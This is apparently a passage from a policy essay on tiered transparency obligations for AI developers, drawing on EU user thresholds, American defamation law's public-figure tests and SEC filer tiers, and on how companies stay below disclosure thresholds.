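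Companies that run the model for other people do have usage records. A rule could require each company to report how many users it has and which model it runs, and the regulator could add up the totals. If three hosting companies reported 20 million users each, the regulator would know that the model reached at most 60 million people through them, since some people might use more than one. The total would still miss anyone who ran the model privately. This seems acceptable for a rule about effects on the public, but it would be a serious gap in a rule about dangerous misuse.

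The developer of an open model should not have to disclose facts it cannot know. It can describe the model, its known faults and the tests it ran. The hosting companies can report how people use the model and what goes wrong.

A model can reach more people than any one of the applications that other companies build on it. Suppose a travel planner, a tutoring app and a shopping assistant each have 20 million users in the EU and rely on the same model. A fault in that model could affect up to 60 million people. But the Digital Services Act counts each service separately, so none of the three would reach its threshold of 45 million users, even if the Act covered this kind of service. Under the AI Act's test, the model would have only three business users, far short of the 10,000 required.

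A drafter can address this by counting users at both levels. Each application's provider would count its own users and disclose how well the application works. The model's developer would count the people who use it through any application, and disclose faults and changes that could affect all of them. The developer may see only requests from the travel company's servers, so the law would have to require the travel company to pass on its user count. California's SB 942 already does something similar by requiring a company that licenses its system to others to bind them by contract to keep the system's ability to add hidden marks.

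The benefits system in the first table needs a test based on what it does. Bommasani and colleagues note that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, giving employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice as examples. If the system wrongly refuses 2 percent of its 240,000 claimants, each year 4,800 people lose money they are entitled to and have no other welfare office to apply to.

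A law could set a lower threshold for such decisions and count the people affected, but even that would exempt a system for a small town. It would be simpler to cover any system that decides who receives public benefits, however few people use it. The EU AI Act does this by classifying as high-risk the systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for public benefits. The agency and its supplier could then disclose error rates, the reasons for decisions and how often appeals succeed.

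### Disclosing everyday errors and catastrophic risks

The total harm from everyday errors grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. If N people use a system in a year, a fraction r of them suffer an error, and each error costs s on average, the yearly harm is:

H = N × r × s

Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about their medicines each year, and one in 10,000 receives advice that leads to a hospital visit costing $5,000. The errors cause 1,000 visits and cost $5 million a year. If a duty to measure and publish the error rate costs the company $500,000 a year and leads it to halve that rate, the duty saves $2.5 million in hospital costs. With only 100,000 users, the same duty would cost $500,000 and save $25,000. It would break even at 2 million users.

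This is the best argument for scaling disclosure to reach, and it also indicates what a company should disclose. Besides the number of users, the regulator needs to know how often the system makes mistakes, how serious they are and which groups of people they affect. The company can learn much of this only once people are using the system, so it makes sense for the duty to begin after release.

A single malicious user could cause a catastrophe, though a service with more users is more likely to include such a person. If one person in 10 million would try to use a model in an attack, a service with 200 million users would have 20 of them on average, and a service with a million would have 0.1. But this assumes that attackers choose services as the general public does, and they are likely to look for the most capable model they can get. A rule that required safety tests only above 45 million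 users would exempt a highly dangerous model with a thousand subscribers.

A reach trigger also comes too late for dangerous-ability tests, which the public needs before a model's release. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody can determine a model's downstream impact until after its deployment. ChatGPT's search function launched in October 2024, and the Digital Services Act's extra duties will apply to it more than two years later. That delay is tolerable for a study of how citations affect newspapers, but a model that could help someone build a weapon might already have caused harm by then.

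## How the public-figure tests of defamation law judge case by case

American courts have sorted people by power and prominence since the 1960s without using a numerical threshold. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations. A private person usually has to show that the publisher was careless, while a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A judge decides which rule applies by looking at how prominent the person is and what part they have played in public life.

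A regulator could similarly judge AI companies case by case, which would help with very important companies that fall below every threshold for users, revenue or computing power. The defamation cases give some idea of how well this approach works, how long it takes and how people exploit it.

### From public officials to public figures

As Justice Brennan explained in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), L. B. Sullivan was one of three elected commissioners of Montgomery, Alabama, and supervised its police. The New York Times had printed an advertisement that supported civil rights protests by Black students and implicitly criticised the local police. Some details in the advertisement were wrong. Under Alabama law, the newspaper could defend itself only by proving the statements true, even if it had acted in good faith and taken reasonable care.

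The Supreme Court thought that making publishers pay for every error would deter true statements as well as false ones. Suppose a newspaper is 95 percent sure of a story about a police chief, and an error would cost it $2 million in damages. Publishing the story then has an expected cost of $100,000, which may be more than a local paper can risk. If the paper drops 20 such stories, it will avoid about one error, but its readers will miss about 19 true stories.

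The Court therefore held that a public official can win damages for a falsehood about his official conduct only by proving that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Lawyers call this "actual malice", although it does not mean spite. The evidence must be clear and convincing, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not". Failing to check a story does not by itself prove actual malice.

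In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures in *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* and a companion case. The Saturday Evening Post had accused Wally Butts, of the University of Georgia, of conspiring to fix a football game. The Associated Press had misreported the role of Edwin Walker, a former major general, in a campus riot. A private alumni association paid Butts's salary, and Walker had resigned from the Army, so neither man was a public official. But a majority of the justices agreed that the rule should cover people who are closely involved in important public questions or famous enough to shape events. Butts still won his case, but Walker lost.

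Four years later, Brennan proposed applying the rule to any statement on a matter of public interest, whoever it was about. The eight justices who heard the case wrote five opinions, none with more than three votes.

### The two reasons in Gertz

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court rejected Brennan's proposal. A Chicago policeman had killed a youth, and the youth's family hired a lawyer named Elmer Gertz to sue the policeman. A magazine that published the views of the John Birch Society, an anti-Communist group, then accused Gertz of helping to frame the policeman as part of a Communist plot. It called Gertz a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. These accusations were false, and according to the Court, the managing editor made no effort to check them.

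The Supreme Court decided that private people should not have to prove actual malice to win compensation, and gave two reasons for treating public figures differently. First, public figures can usually get reporters to publish their side of the story. The Court admitted that a reply seldom undoes the damage, but private people often cannot even get one published. Second, and more important to the Court, public figures have usually chosen a role that invites scrutiny. This is not true of all of them, but the Court allowed publishers to assume it.

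A few people are so famous or influential that they are public figures for all purposes. A limited-purpose public figure has joined a particular controversy, usually to influence its outcome, and counts as public only on that subject. Gertz was neither. He had written books on law and held posts in civic groups, but none of the prospective jurors at his trial had heard of him, and he had never discussed the policeman's case with the press.

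### Deciding who has entered a controversy

The Court held that three later plaintiffs were private figures, even though they had received much more publicity than Gertz. Mary Alice Firestone sued Time magazine for reporting that her husband, an heir to an industrial fortune, had won a divorce on grounds of extreme cruelty and adultery. The divorce court had never found that she committed adultery. In *Time v. Firestone* (1976), Justice Rehnquist wrote that a divorce was not a public controversy just because the public found it interesting. She had held a few press conferences, but not to influence any wider issue, and she could not end her marriage without going to court.

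*Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) arose after Senator William Proxmire gave his "Golden Fleece" award, a mock prize for wasting public money, to the federal agencies that sponsored the scientist Ronald Hutchinson's research. Newspapers had reported Hutchinson's grants and printed his reply to the award. The Supreme Court held that neither fact made him a public figure, because many scientists receive grants and a chance to answer one attack is not regular access to the press.

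On the same day, the Court decided *Wolston v. Reader's Digest*. In 1958, Ilya Wolston had failed to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet spies, apparently because of poor mental health, and pleaded guilty to contempt of court. Over six weeks, newspapers in Washington and New York ran 15 stories mentioning the matter. Sixteen years later, a book listed him as a Soviet agent. The Court held that his failure to appear was newsworthy but did not make him a public figure, because he had not been trying to influence public opinion.

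Many lower courts now apply these decisions using three steps from *Waldbaum v. Fairchild Publications*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1980. Eric Waldbaum had run a consumer cooperative with a chain of supermarkets. When it dismissed him, a trade paper reported that the cooperative had been losing money, and he sued.

The judge first identifies the controversy, which must be a real public dispute whose outcome will affect people outside it. The judge then weighs the person's role, which must be more than trivial. The person must have tried to influence the outcome or held a position that made such influence likely. Finally, the judge checks whether the disputed statement is relevant to that role.

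Waldbaum had promoted changes that the supermarket industry was debating, such as unit pricing, which lets shoppers compare the price per pound of different packages. The court held that he was a limited-purpose public figure on matters of the cooperative's policies and management. If the paper had falsely accused him of cheating at golf, he could probably have sued as a private person.

### How courts classify companies

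Courts disagree on how to apply these tests to companies. In *Martin Marietta v. Evening Star* (1976), a federal trial judge in Washington reasoned that the law gives private people extra protection partly out of respect for human dignity, which a corporation does not have. On this view, nearly every company that sued over a matter of public interest would have to prove actual malice.

Other judges have looked at what the company did. In *Steaks Unlimited v. Deaner* (1980), an appeals court held that a meat seller had made itself a public figure, at least for comment on its sale, by running an intense advertising campaign. In *Snead v. Redland Aggregates* (1993), another appeals court held that a British supplier of crushed stone was a private figure, after considering how well ordinary people in the area knew the company, what kind of business it was in and how much press attention it normally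 received.

Organisations that count as public figures can lose claims they consider strong. According to Reason, Justice Clarence Thomas objected in 2022 that Coral Ridge, a Christian ministry, could not hold the Southern Poverty Law Center to account for calling it a hate group, because it could not prove actual malice. But some companies have recovered large sums. *Brief in Opposition* (Bolger, Holoszyc-Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), written by CNN's lawyers, lists the voting-machine company Dominion among the public figures who have won verdicts or settlements. Fox News paid Dominion $787 million.

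The test in *Snead* would easily cover a company that advertises its chatbot on television, but it could miss one that supplies models to half the country's hospitals if patients have never heard of it. A disclosure rule should therefore be based on how much people depend on a company, whether or not they know its name.

### How people exploit the tests

Publishers benefit when courts treat more people as public figures, and Goodale's *Public or Private Figures* (1979) described the press as nervous when the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Hutchinson* and *Wolston*. A publisher could accuse an unknown scientist of fraud, wait for an uproar, and then cite the uproar as evidence that he was a public figure. In *Hutchinson*, the Court held that defendants cannot create their own defence by making the plaintiff a public figure in this way.

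Powerful people can exploit the tests by staying out of sight. An investor might secretly pay for a dozen campaigns to change a city's housing policy, while a retired teacher speaks against them at public meetings. Both have entered the controversy, but a newspaper may be unable to prove that the investor has, and few people would recognise his name. The teacher could therefore have less protection than the investor, although she has far less power.

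Judges also reach different conclusions from the same facts. A federal judge in Georgia compared defining public figures to nailing a jellyfish to a wall. In *Hutchinson* and *Wolston*, the trial and appeals courts both found that the plaintiff was a public figure, and the Supreme Court reversed in both cases. In *Wolston*, the appeals court wrote that the plaintiff had stepped into the spotlight, while the Supreme Court thought it more accurate to say that the government had dragged him there.

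The internet has made the tests harder to apply. Mondaq's *Public Figure Status in the Age of Social Media* reports Justice Neil Gorsuch's concern that private citizens can become public figures overnight, which may make people reluctant to join public debates. For example, a passenger who posts a complaint about an airline may have ten million readers by the evening without wanting any role in public life. Under a strict reading of *Gertz* and *Wolston*, she should remain a private figure, because attention alone does not make someone a public figure. But a judge might decide that she posted to change the airline's policy, and treat her as a public figure for that reason.

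### The dispute over the actual malice rule

Thomas and Gorsuch both want the Court to reconsider the rule. They said so in *Berisha v. Lawson* (2021), in which the son of a former Albanian prime minister had sued over a book about arms dealers. Thomas argued that the rule has no basis in the Constitution's text, history or structure, and that the opposite rule used to apply.

Gorsuch argued that publishing has changed since 1964. Courthouse News quotes him questioning whether critics still need special protection when "everyone carries a soapbox in their hands". He thought the rule now encouraged falsehoods, because publishers can avoid liability by not checking their facts. The Free Speech Center's *Berisha v. Lawson* adds that he criticised lower courts for treating so many kinds of people as limited-purpose public figures.

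The Supreme Court most recently declined to reconsider the rule on 29 June 2026, when it refused to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's $300 million suit against CNN. Dershowitz claimed that CNN distorted an argument he made while defending President Trump at his 2020 impeachment trial. According to the ABA Journal, the appeals court concluded that CNN's reporters sincerely believed what they said. The Supreme Court gave no reasons in its short order (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court won't revive Alan Dershowitz's $300 million defamation suit against CNN*, 2026). Thomas dissented, joined by Gorsuch, and wrote in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026) that the founding generation, if anything, gave public figures stronger claims.

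The refusal leaves the rule in place but does not mean the other seven justices endorse it. Bolger and colleagues had told the Court that Florida law requires proof of actual malice anyway, so Dershowitz would have lost even if the justices had overturned *Sullivan*.

They also defended the rule itself, arguing that people who fear a lawsuit will keep quiet even about things they believe are true, and that public figures can now respond to falsehoods more easily than ever. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026) argues that the rule stops powerful people from overwhelming their critics with expensive lawsuits. It also reports that the journalist David Enrich found errors in a study Gorsuch had relied on.

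Publishers still lose some cases. In August 2026 a jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, because the New York Times had falsely placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting. Dan Kennedy, in *Times v. Sullivan*, notes that $7.5 million of the award was punitive damages, and expects the newspaper to appeal. Even a private figure generally must prove actual malice to win punitive damages over a matter of public concern.

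Thomas's historical argument has little bearing on whether a disclosure law should have tiers. Gorsuch's argument is more relevant, because it suggests that a test based on prominence can become outdated when technology changes. CNN's lawyers may have unintentionally given him some support. If everyone can reply online, the ability to reply no longer separates public figures from private people as clearly as it did in 1974. It still separates them somewhat, since a senator's reply may reach millions of people and the airline passenger's may reach 300.

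### What the analogy supports

Becoming a public figure weakens a person's protection against defamation but does not oblige the person to disclose anything. A film star can refuse every interview and still have to prove actual malice when she sues a magazine. The defamation cases therefore do not establish that prominent companies should have to disclose more. They support tiered disclosure only if the reasons behind them also apply to AI companies.

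Voluntary exposure applies fairly well to AI developers. A developer that advertises a chatbot for medical questions has chosen to influence people's health, so it has little reason to object when they ask how often the chatbot is wrong. The developer also has more control over its exposure than most people in the news, because it can withdraw the product.

But choice should not be a requirement for AI developers, though it nearly is for limited-purpose public figures. The Court protected Wolston because it would be unfair to penalise a man for attention he never sought. If doctors start relying on a chatbot that its developer intended for students, their patients face the same danger as if it had been intended for doctors. A company's interest in keeping its error rates private is also weaker than a person's interest in his reputation.

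Access to the media is a weaker basis for transparency duties. A large developer can easily answer its critics, so it needs less protection from them, but that is not a reason to make it publish anything. A better reason is that critics often lack the facts. The *Sullivan* rule protects a journalist who honestly gets a chatbot's error rate wrong, but it does not help her find the right figure, as a duty to publish it would. The case for that duty comes from the developer's power over the people who rely on it.

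The First Amendment also restricts laws that force people to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish an error rate should be easier to defend, because the rate is a fact about the company's own product. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a duty to explain which political answers the company considers extreme.

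### A general tier and a limited tier for AI

An AI law could adopt the distinction between all-purpose and limited-purpose public figures. This is an inference from the reasoning in *Gertz*. The justices did not propose it, and no court has applied it to AI.

The general tier would be for a few developers with pervasive power, meaning that people and organisations in many fields depend on their models and could not easily replace them. The regulator would look at how many organisations use the models, what they use them for and how long switching would take. A supplier to hospitals, banks and courts could belong in this tier even if the public had never heard of it. The duties in this tier would cover the whole company.

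Developers that had entered a particular field would fall in the limited tier and would have to disclose only information relevant to that field. The table gives three examples.

| Field | Signs that a developer has entered it | What it would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Training on patient cases, or advertising to patients | Error rates on medical questions, and known dangerous mistakes |
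| Elections | Promoting a voting guide, or a contract with an election office | Wrong answers about voting, and how quickly it corrects them |
| Hiring | Selling a tool that ranks applicants | Rejection rates by group, and how employers can check a decision |

The regulator could adapt the three steps from *Waldbaum* by defining the field, asking whether the developer had more than a trivial part in it, and limiting the duties to information about that part. For instance, a company with 30 employees might turn a downloadable model into a symptom checker with 40,000 users. Its revenue and training compute would be far below the thresholds in the state laws. In the limited tier, it would publish its medical error rates, but would not need a safety framework about cyberattacks or a report on how its model answers election questions.

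General-purpose chatbots are harder to assign to a field, because people ask them about everything. If a developer adds a notice that its chatbot does not give medical advice but pays for advertisements in which patients thank it, the regulator should give more weight to the advertisements. It should also treat a developer as having entered a field if the developer knows that many people use its system there and continues to serve them. If 3 percent of a chatbot's 100 million users ask about their medicines, that is 3 million people, more than most specialised medical apps have.

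The rule in *Hutchinson* would be useful here too. A competitor could run a publicity campaign portraying a start-up's writing assistant as a threat to elections, then ask the regulator to impose election duties on the start-up. Officials might also cite the publicity from their own investigation. The law should require evidence of what the developer did or how people used its system, and should not count news coverage as evidence of either.

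The limited tier would not work for catastrophic risks. A model may be able to help someone make a biological weapon even if its developer never trained it for biology or advertised it to scientists. For these risks, a model's capabilities should trigger the obligations, regardless of the fields its developer has chosen.

### A flexible standard or a fixed number

In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court preferred broad rules to balancing free speech against reputation in each case, although such rules would treat some different cases alike. It thought case-by-case balancing would make results unpredictable and the lower courts impossible to supervise. Justice Harry Blackmun saw some illogic in the line the majority drew, but he gave the opinion its fifth vote because he thought a clear majority rule was more important.

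Classifying people case by case can still take years. Time published its report on the Firestones' divorce in December 1967, but the Supreme Court did not decide until 1976 that Mary Alice Firestone was a private figure. Even then, it sent the case back because no Florida court had properly determined whether Time was at fault. An AI developer could replace its model dozens of times in the eight years it took to settle Firestone's status.

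A fixed threshold is faster and usually cheaper to apply than case-by-case judgment. A developer can compare its revenue with the threshold in an afternoon, and two officials will normally reach the same answer. Companies can still sue over what counts toward the threshold, as Zalando did over which of its visitors to include. A fixed threshold also misclassifies unusual companies, such as a supplier that earns very little but that hospitals cannot replace.

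Suppose a regulator must classify 200 developers. Applying a fixed number costs $5,000 per developer, or $1 million in total, and puts 12 of them in the wrong tier. A full investigation costs $100,000 per developer, or $20 million in total, and misplaces four. The additional $19 million prevents eight mistakes, at about $2.4 million each. If the regulator instead applied the number to all 200 and then investigated the 20 most doubtful cases, it would spend $3 million. If those investigations corrected six mistakes, the additional $2 million would come to about $330,000 per mistake.

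These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it makes sense to use a number first and judgement second. The regulator could find the doubtful cases through the short form and complaints from users. It should publish the reasons for each decision so that similar companies can predict how it will treat them. How much discretion the officials should have, and who should check it, depends on the wider system for moving companies between tiers.

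For the limited tier, the law could list the fields itself and leave only the developer's role in them to judgement. An unsure developer could describe its product to the regulator and get a binding answer within, say, 30 days. It could appeal the answer, but it should have to give the regulator its error rates in the meantime. The regulator could keep them confidential until the appeal ended, because publication is irreversible, but could warn the public sooner if they revealed a serious danger.

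## How securities law sets disclosure tiers and how companies avoided them

American securities law sorts about 6,000 companies into disclosure tiers every year, almost entirely by fixed numbers, so nobody has to judge how prominent a company is. Each company's finance department compares a few figures with the thresholds, and the result determines how much the company must publish and how soon. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which runs the system, has given smaller companies lighter duties for decades, so researchers have been able to study how companies respond. Some deliberately stayed just below a threshold, and others arranged their shareholdings so that most of their owners did not count toward a threshold.

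### When a private company must start reporting

A private company doesn't have to publish its accounts until it lists its shares on an exchange, sells shares in a registered public offering, or has so many shareholders that the law treats its shares as widely held. It must then file regular public reports with the SEC. These reports are meant to give people who buy shares from other investors the kind of information they would have had in a public offering.

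A company with more than $10 million in assets counts as widely held, and has to report, if it has at least 2,000 shareholders of record, meaning names on its own register, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are people and institutions the rules treat as rich or expert enough to look after themselves. Until 2012 the limit was 500 shareholders of any kind. Congress raised it in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which also stopped counting employees who had received their shares as pay.

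A start-up with $5 billion in assets and 1,500 accredited investors would therefore have had to publish its accounts in 2011 but not today. The test is a kind of reach trigger, but it counts investors rather than customers, so a company with 100 million customers and 40 shareholders can keep its accounts private.

### The tiers for companies that report

A reporting company's tier depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. If a company has 100 million shares priced at $20 and its founders hold 40 million of them, the company is worth $2 billion and its float is $1.2 billion. The SEC uses float to estimate how closely the market follows a company and whether the company can afford to report quickly and in detail.

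The table shows the three main tiers, with 2024 figures from *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the SEC's proposal to replace those tiers.

| Tier | Public float | Annual report due | Share of companies | Share of total float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer | $700 million or more | 60 days after year end | 35.4% | 98.8% |
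| Accelerated filer | $75 million to $700 million | 75 days | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| Non-accelerated filer | Under $75 million, or under $700 million with revenue below $100 million | 90 days | 51.9% | 0.7% |

The most disputed duty is an audit of internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers to assess these controls every year and an outside auditor to report on their assessment. Congress later exempted companies in the lowest tier from the requirement to get an auditor's report.

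In 2019 the SEC estimated the cost of that report at $210,000 per company per year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later studied 98 companies that had lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year of the change, although the new duty probably explains only part of the increase. That increase is about 0.3 percent of a $75 million float and about 0.01 percent of a $2 billion one.

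Two other categories overlap with the three tiers. One is the smaller reporting company, which has a float below $250 million, or a float below $700 million and revenue under $100 million. It can publish two years of audited accounts instead of three, describe the pay of three executives instead of five, and leave its main risks out of its regular reports.

In the JOBS Act, Congress created temporary relief for newly listed companies that qualify as emerging growth companies. The relief lasts up to five years and includes an exemption from the auditor's report on controls. A company loses it early if its annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if it issues more than $1 billion of debt in three years, or if it becomes a large accelerated filer.

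### The proposal of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to reduce all this to two main tiers. A company would enter the upper tier only if it had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and had been a reporting company for at least 60 months. All other companies would be in the lower tier. They would get most of the relief that small and newly listed companies have now, and would not need an auditor's report on their controls. The smallest of them, with assets of $35 million or less, would also get an extra 30 days to file their annual reports.

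Companies now measure their float on the last business day of their second financial quarter. Under the proposal, they would use the average share price over the last ten trading days of that quarter. Suppose outsiders hold 100 million shares, which trade at $19 for nine days and jump to $25 on the tenth because of a takeover rumour. The float is $2.5 billion on the single-day method but $1.96 billion on the ten-day average, so the rumour would not lift the company above the threshold.

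The two-year condition applies both to moving up a tier and to moving down. In the SEC's example, a company has a float of $1.9 billion in 2025 and $2.3 billion in 2026, and stays in the lower tier. If its float is $2.5 billion in 2027, it moves up, starting with the annual report for that year. If its float falls to $1.9 billion instead, the earliest it could move up is 2029. Cleary (2026), a law firm's summary of the proposal, notes that every company would have at least a year's warning before changing tier.

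Giving companies this warning would make some of them harder for investors to compare. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka (2026), in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, point out that two companies with the same float could have different duties because one had been above $2 billion the year before and the other had not.

About 19 percent of companies, holding 93.5 percent of all public float, would be in the upper tier. The rest would get the lighter disclosure. The SEC expects companies to save about $1.9 billion a year in total. It chose the $2 billion threshold to restore roughly the coverage of 2005, when the $700 million threshold was new and covered 18 percent of companies and nearly 95 percent of float. Adjusting the old threshold for inflation would have raised it to $1.15 billion, and adjusting it for the rise in the S&P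 500, to $3.85 billion.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, presents the proposal as part of his plan to "make IPOs great again" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). The number of companies filing annual reports on the forms for domestic companies fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and Atkins blames the rules for much of the decline. If a private company lists because its duties would be lighter, the public learns more about it than before, even if it discloses less than listed companies do now. Another commissioner, Hester Peirce, complained that companies and their lawyers need flow charts to work out a company's present tier.

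Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, wrote to the SEC in July that he supported simpler tiers but not this version. By his count, it would move 1,386 companies that now make full disclosure to a regime designed for small and new ones. He argued that Congress meant the relief for emerging growth companies to be a temporary start, and that the SEC would make it permanent for most public companies. He also doubted that Congress had given the SEC the power to do this.

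He rejected the 93.5 percent figure as a measure of what investors would keep. It treats the stock market as one portfolio, while the present rules treat each company separately. Someone whose savings are in one $1.5 billion company learns nothing about it from the fuller reports of larger companies. The SEC's figure is more reassuring for people who own index funds, because smaller companies are a small part of what they hold. Anyone setting a threshold for AI systems by the share of users covered faces the same choice, since a rule that covers 95 percent of users leaves the rest with no information about the systems they depend on.

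Georgiev's best example is GE Vernova, an energy company that General Electric split off in 2024. It has about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion, 72 times the proposed threshold. It already files in the top tier and pays for the auditor's report. The proposal would move it to a lower tier because it has reported under its own name for less than 60 months. Georgiev's list also includes GE HealthCare and Reddit.

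The SEC expected the 60-month condition to matter little, since removing it would raise the share of companies in the upper tier from 19.2 percent to only 20.7 percent, a difference of about 90 companies. But that count does not show how big the companies are. In its proposal, the SEC asked whether the very largest newcomers need so long. Georgiev suggested two changes that would be easy to make: letting companies already in the top tier stay there, and giving large spin-offs a much shorter wait before the auditor's report.

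In August the lawyer Dave Lynn expected the SEC to adopt the proposal quickly and thought the changes might apply from the start of 2027 (*Back to School Edition*, 2026). At the end of October the SEC had not adopted it, and the tiers in the table above remained in force.

### Companies just below a threshold

If companies try to stay under a threshold, unusually many should be just below it and unusually few just above, a pattern economists call bunching. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, looked for bunching in the floats that American listed companies reported between 1994 and 2018.

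Ewens and his co-authors studied three thresholds. From 1992 to 2008, companies with a public float below $25 million could use simplified reports. From 2002, those below $75 million had later filing deadlines and did not need an auditor's report on their internal controls. From 2012, newly listed companies kept the relief for emerging growth companies only while their float was below $700 million. The researchers found that companies bunched just below all three thresholds while the rules applied. They found no bunching before a threshold existed, after its repeal, or at arbitrary figures with no rule attached, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

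Companies near a threshold mostly kept their float down by using debt instead of shares. For example, a company with a float of $80 million could borrow $6 million to buy back shares from outside investors. This would reduce its float to about $74 million without requiring it to change its business. But the more a company borrows, the more fragile it becomes.

The size of the disadvantage lets economists estimate what the rules cost. Suppose that reducing the float by x million dollars costs a company C dollars a year in extra financial risk, where:

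C = 2,000 × x²

A company whose float would otherwise be $80 million has to shed a little over $5 million to get below $75 million, which costs it about $50,000 a year. If complying with the rules would cost $220,000 a year, it sheds the $5 million. A company at $100 million would have to shed $25 million, at a cost of $1.25 million a year, so it complies. The two costs are equal for a company that has to shed about $10.5 million. Companies that would otherwise have floats between $75 million and $85.5 million should therefore have floats just below $75 million, leaving that range empty.

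Researchers work in the other direction, using the number of missing companies to estimate how far above the threshold the gap extends, then calculating the cost of the rules from that. The numbers in this example are invented, and real data are messier because changes in share prices move companies across the threshold by accident.

On this method, Ewens and colleagues estimate that the disclosure and internal-control rules together cost the median public company 2.1 percent of its yearly operating earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). They put the cost over the company's life at 4.1 percent of its market value, or $8.2 million for a company worth $200 million. The estimate depends on two large assumptions: that other researchers' figures for the harm done by extra debt are right, and that a cost inferred from companies near the thresholds applies to all companies.

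The same study gives Atkins limited support. It examined 21,066 start-ups backed by venture capital and calculated how many more would have gone public under lighter rules. After 2000, such a company had a 0.95 percent chance of listing in an average year. Without the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chance would have been 0.96 percent, partly because many of the candidates were small enough to be exempt. Removing every regulatory cost the study measured would have raised the chance to 1.4 percent, an increase that accounts for 7.4 percent of the fall in listings since the 1990s. On these figures, the SEC's proposal could save companies a lot of money without bringing many new ones to the market.

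Dhammika Dharmapala's *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (2022) examined only the $75 million threshold and found less avoidance. According to the SEC's summary, bunching was more common from 2003 to 2009 and had virtually disappeared between 2010 and 2015. One likely reason is that compliance costs fell, as SEC staff found they did after auditors got a new standard for examining controls in 2007. From 2012, many newly listed companies were also exempt even if their float was $75 million or more. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ewens and his co-authors also estimate that the total cost of the rules rose for a few years after 2002 and then declined.

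Some ways of staying small do more damage than others. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman compared companies below the $75 million threshold with a control group. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to hold down a share price.

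This is more worrying than the bunching study's finding that companies changed their debts but not their operations. The economy loses little when a company swaps shares for debt, but when a company cancels a new factory to stay under a threshold, its customers and potential employees lose something too. The earlier study covers the years just after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when the duty was most expensive and companies had the most reason to take such steps to avoid it.

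A regulator of AI developers could not easily repeat this research. The method requires data on thousands of companies to estimate what the distribution would look like without a rule, and only a handful of developers are likely to be near 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue. If three developers stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, they might be avoiding the law or might have run out of chips. The regulator would have to ask them why they stopped there and rely on the law's anti-avoidance clauses.

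### Shareholders who count as one

Under the test for private companies, a company counts the shareholders named on its register, who are not always the people whose money is at risk. If 700 people invest through a single fund, the register lists only the fund, so the company normally counts one shareholder.

In January 2011 Goldman Sachs invested $450 million in Facebook, then a private company valued at $50 billion, and planned a fund through which its clients could invest up to $1.5 billion more. The reported minimum was $2 million each, so as many as 750 clients could have taken part. Facebook was already approaching the limit of 500 shareholders. If the clients had bought shares directly, they alone could have taken it past the limit, but the fund would have counted as only one shareholder.

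Under an SEC rule, a company must count the underlying investors if it knows, or has reason to know, that they hold its shares in a particular form mainly to get around the reporting test. This motive is hard to prove when a fund has other plausible purposes, such as sparing a company from dealing with hundreds of small investors. Nobody tested the rule on Facebook. Goldman, citing the heavy press coverage, closed the offer to American clients and raised $1 billion from clients abroad.

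Facebook said it expected to pass 500 shareholders during 2011 anyway and would start publishing its accounts by the end of April 2012. It filed for its IPO in February 2012. Two months later the JOBS Act raised the limit to 2,000, so a similar company today could stay private much longer without needing a fund to hide its shareholders.

The counting rule was flawed because Facebook's disclosures would have been equally useful to Goldman's clients whether they held shares directly or through a fund. A rule based on everyone with money at stake would have been harder to apply, because a company does not always know who has invested in a fund that owns its shares, but it would have counted the people the law was meant to protect.

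### Companies that stop reporting

A company can also leave the system. If its shares are not on an exchange and it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record, it can usually stop filing reports, which financial economists call going dark. Its shares can still trade through brokers, but buyers no longer get regular financial statements. The shareholder count again covers only names on the register, so a company with several thousand investors who hold their shares through brokers may qualify.

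Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Wang studied these companies in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (2008). They found a sharp increase in the number going dark, which they attributed largely to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Besides facing higher compliance costs, many of the companies were in financial trouble or had poor prospects. Their share prices fell steeply when they went dark.

The fall in price suggests that investors valued the reports more than the money the company would save by dropping them. Alternatively, investors may have taken the decision as a sign of bad news to come. Either way, the companies that stopped reporting were often the ones their shareholders had the most reason to watch.

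Going private differs from going dark because a buyer acquires the outside investors' shares, which usually leaves nobody outside to inform. The bunching study found that regulatory costs were not a significant reason for going private. This may be partly because a listed company has already paid the start-up costs of complying and cannot recover them by going private.

### Whether the rules were worth their cost

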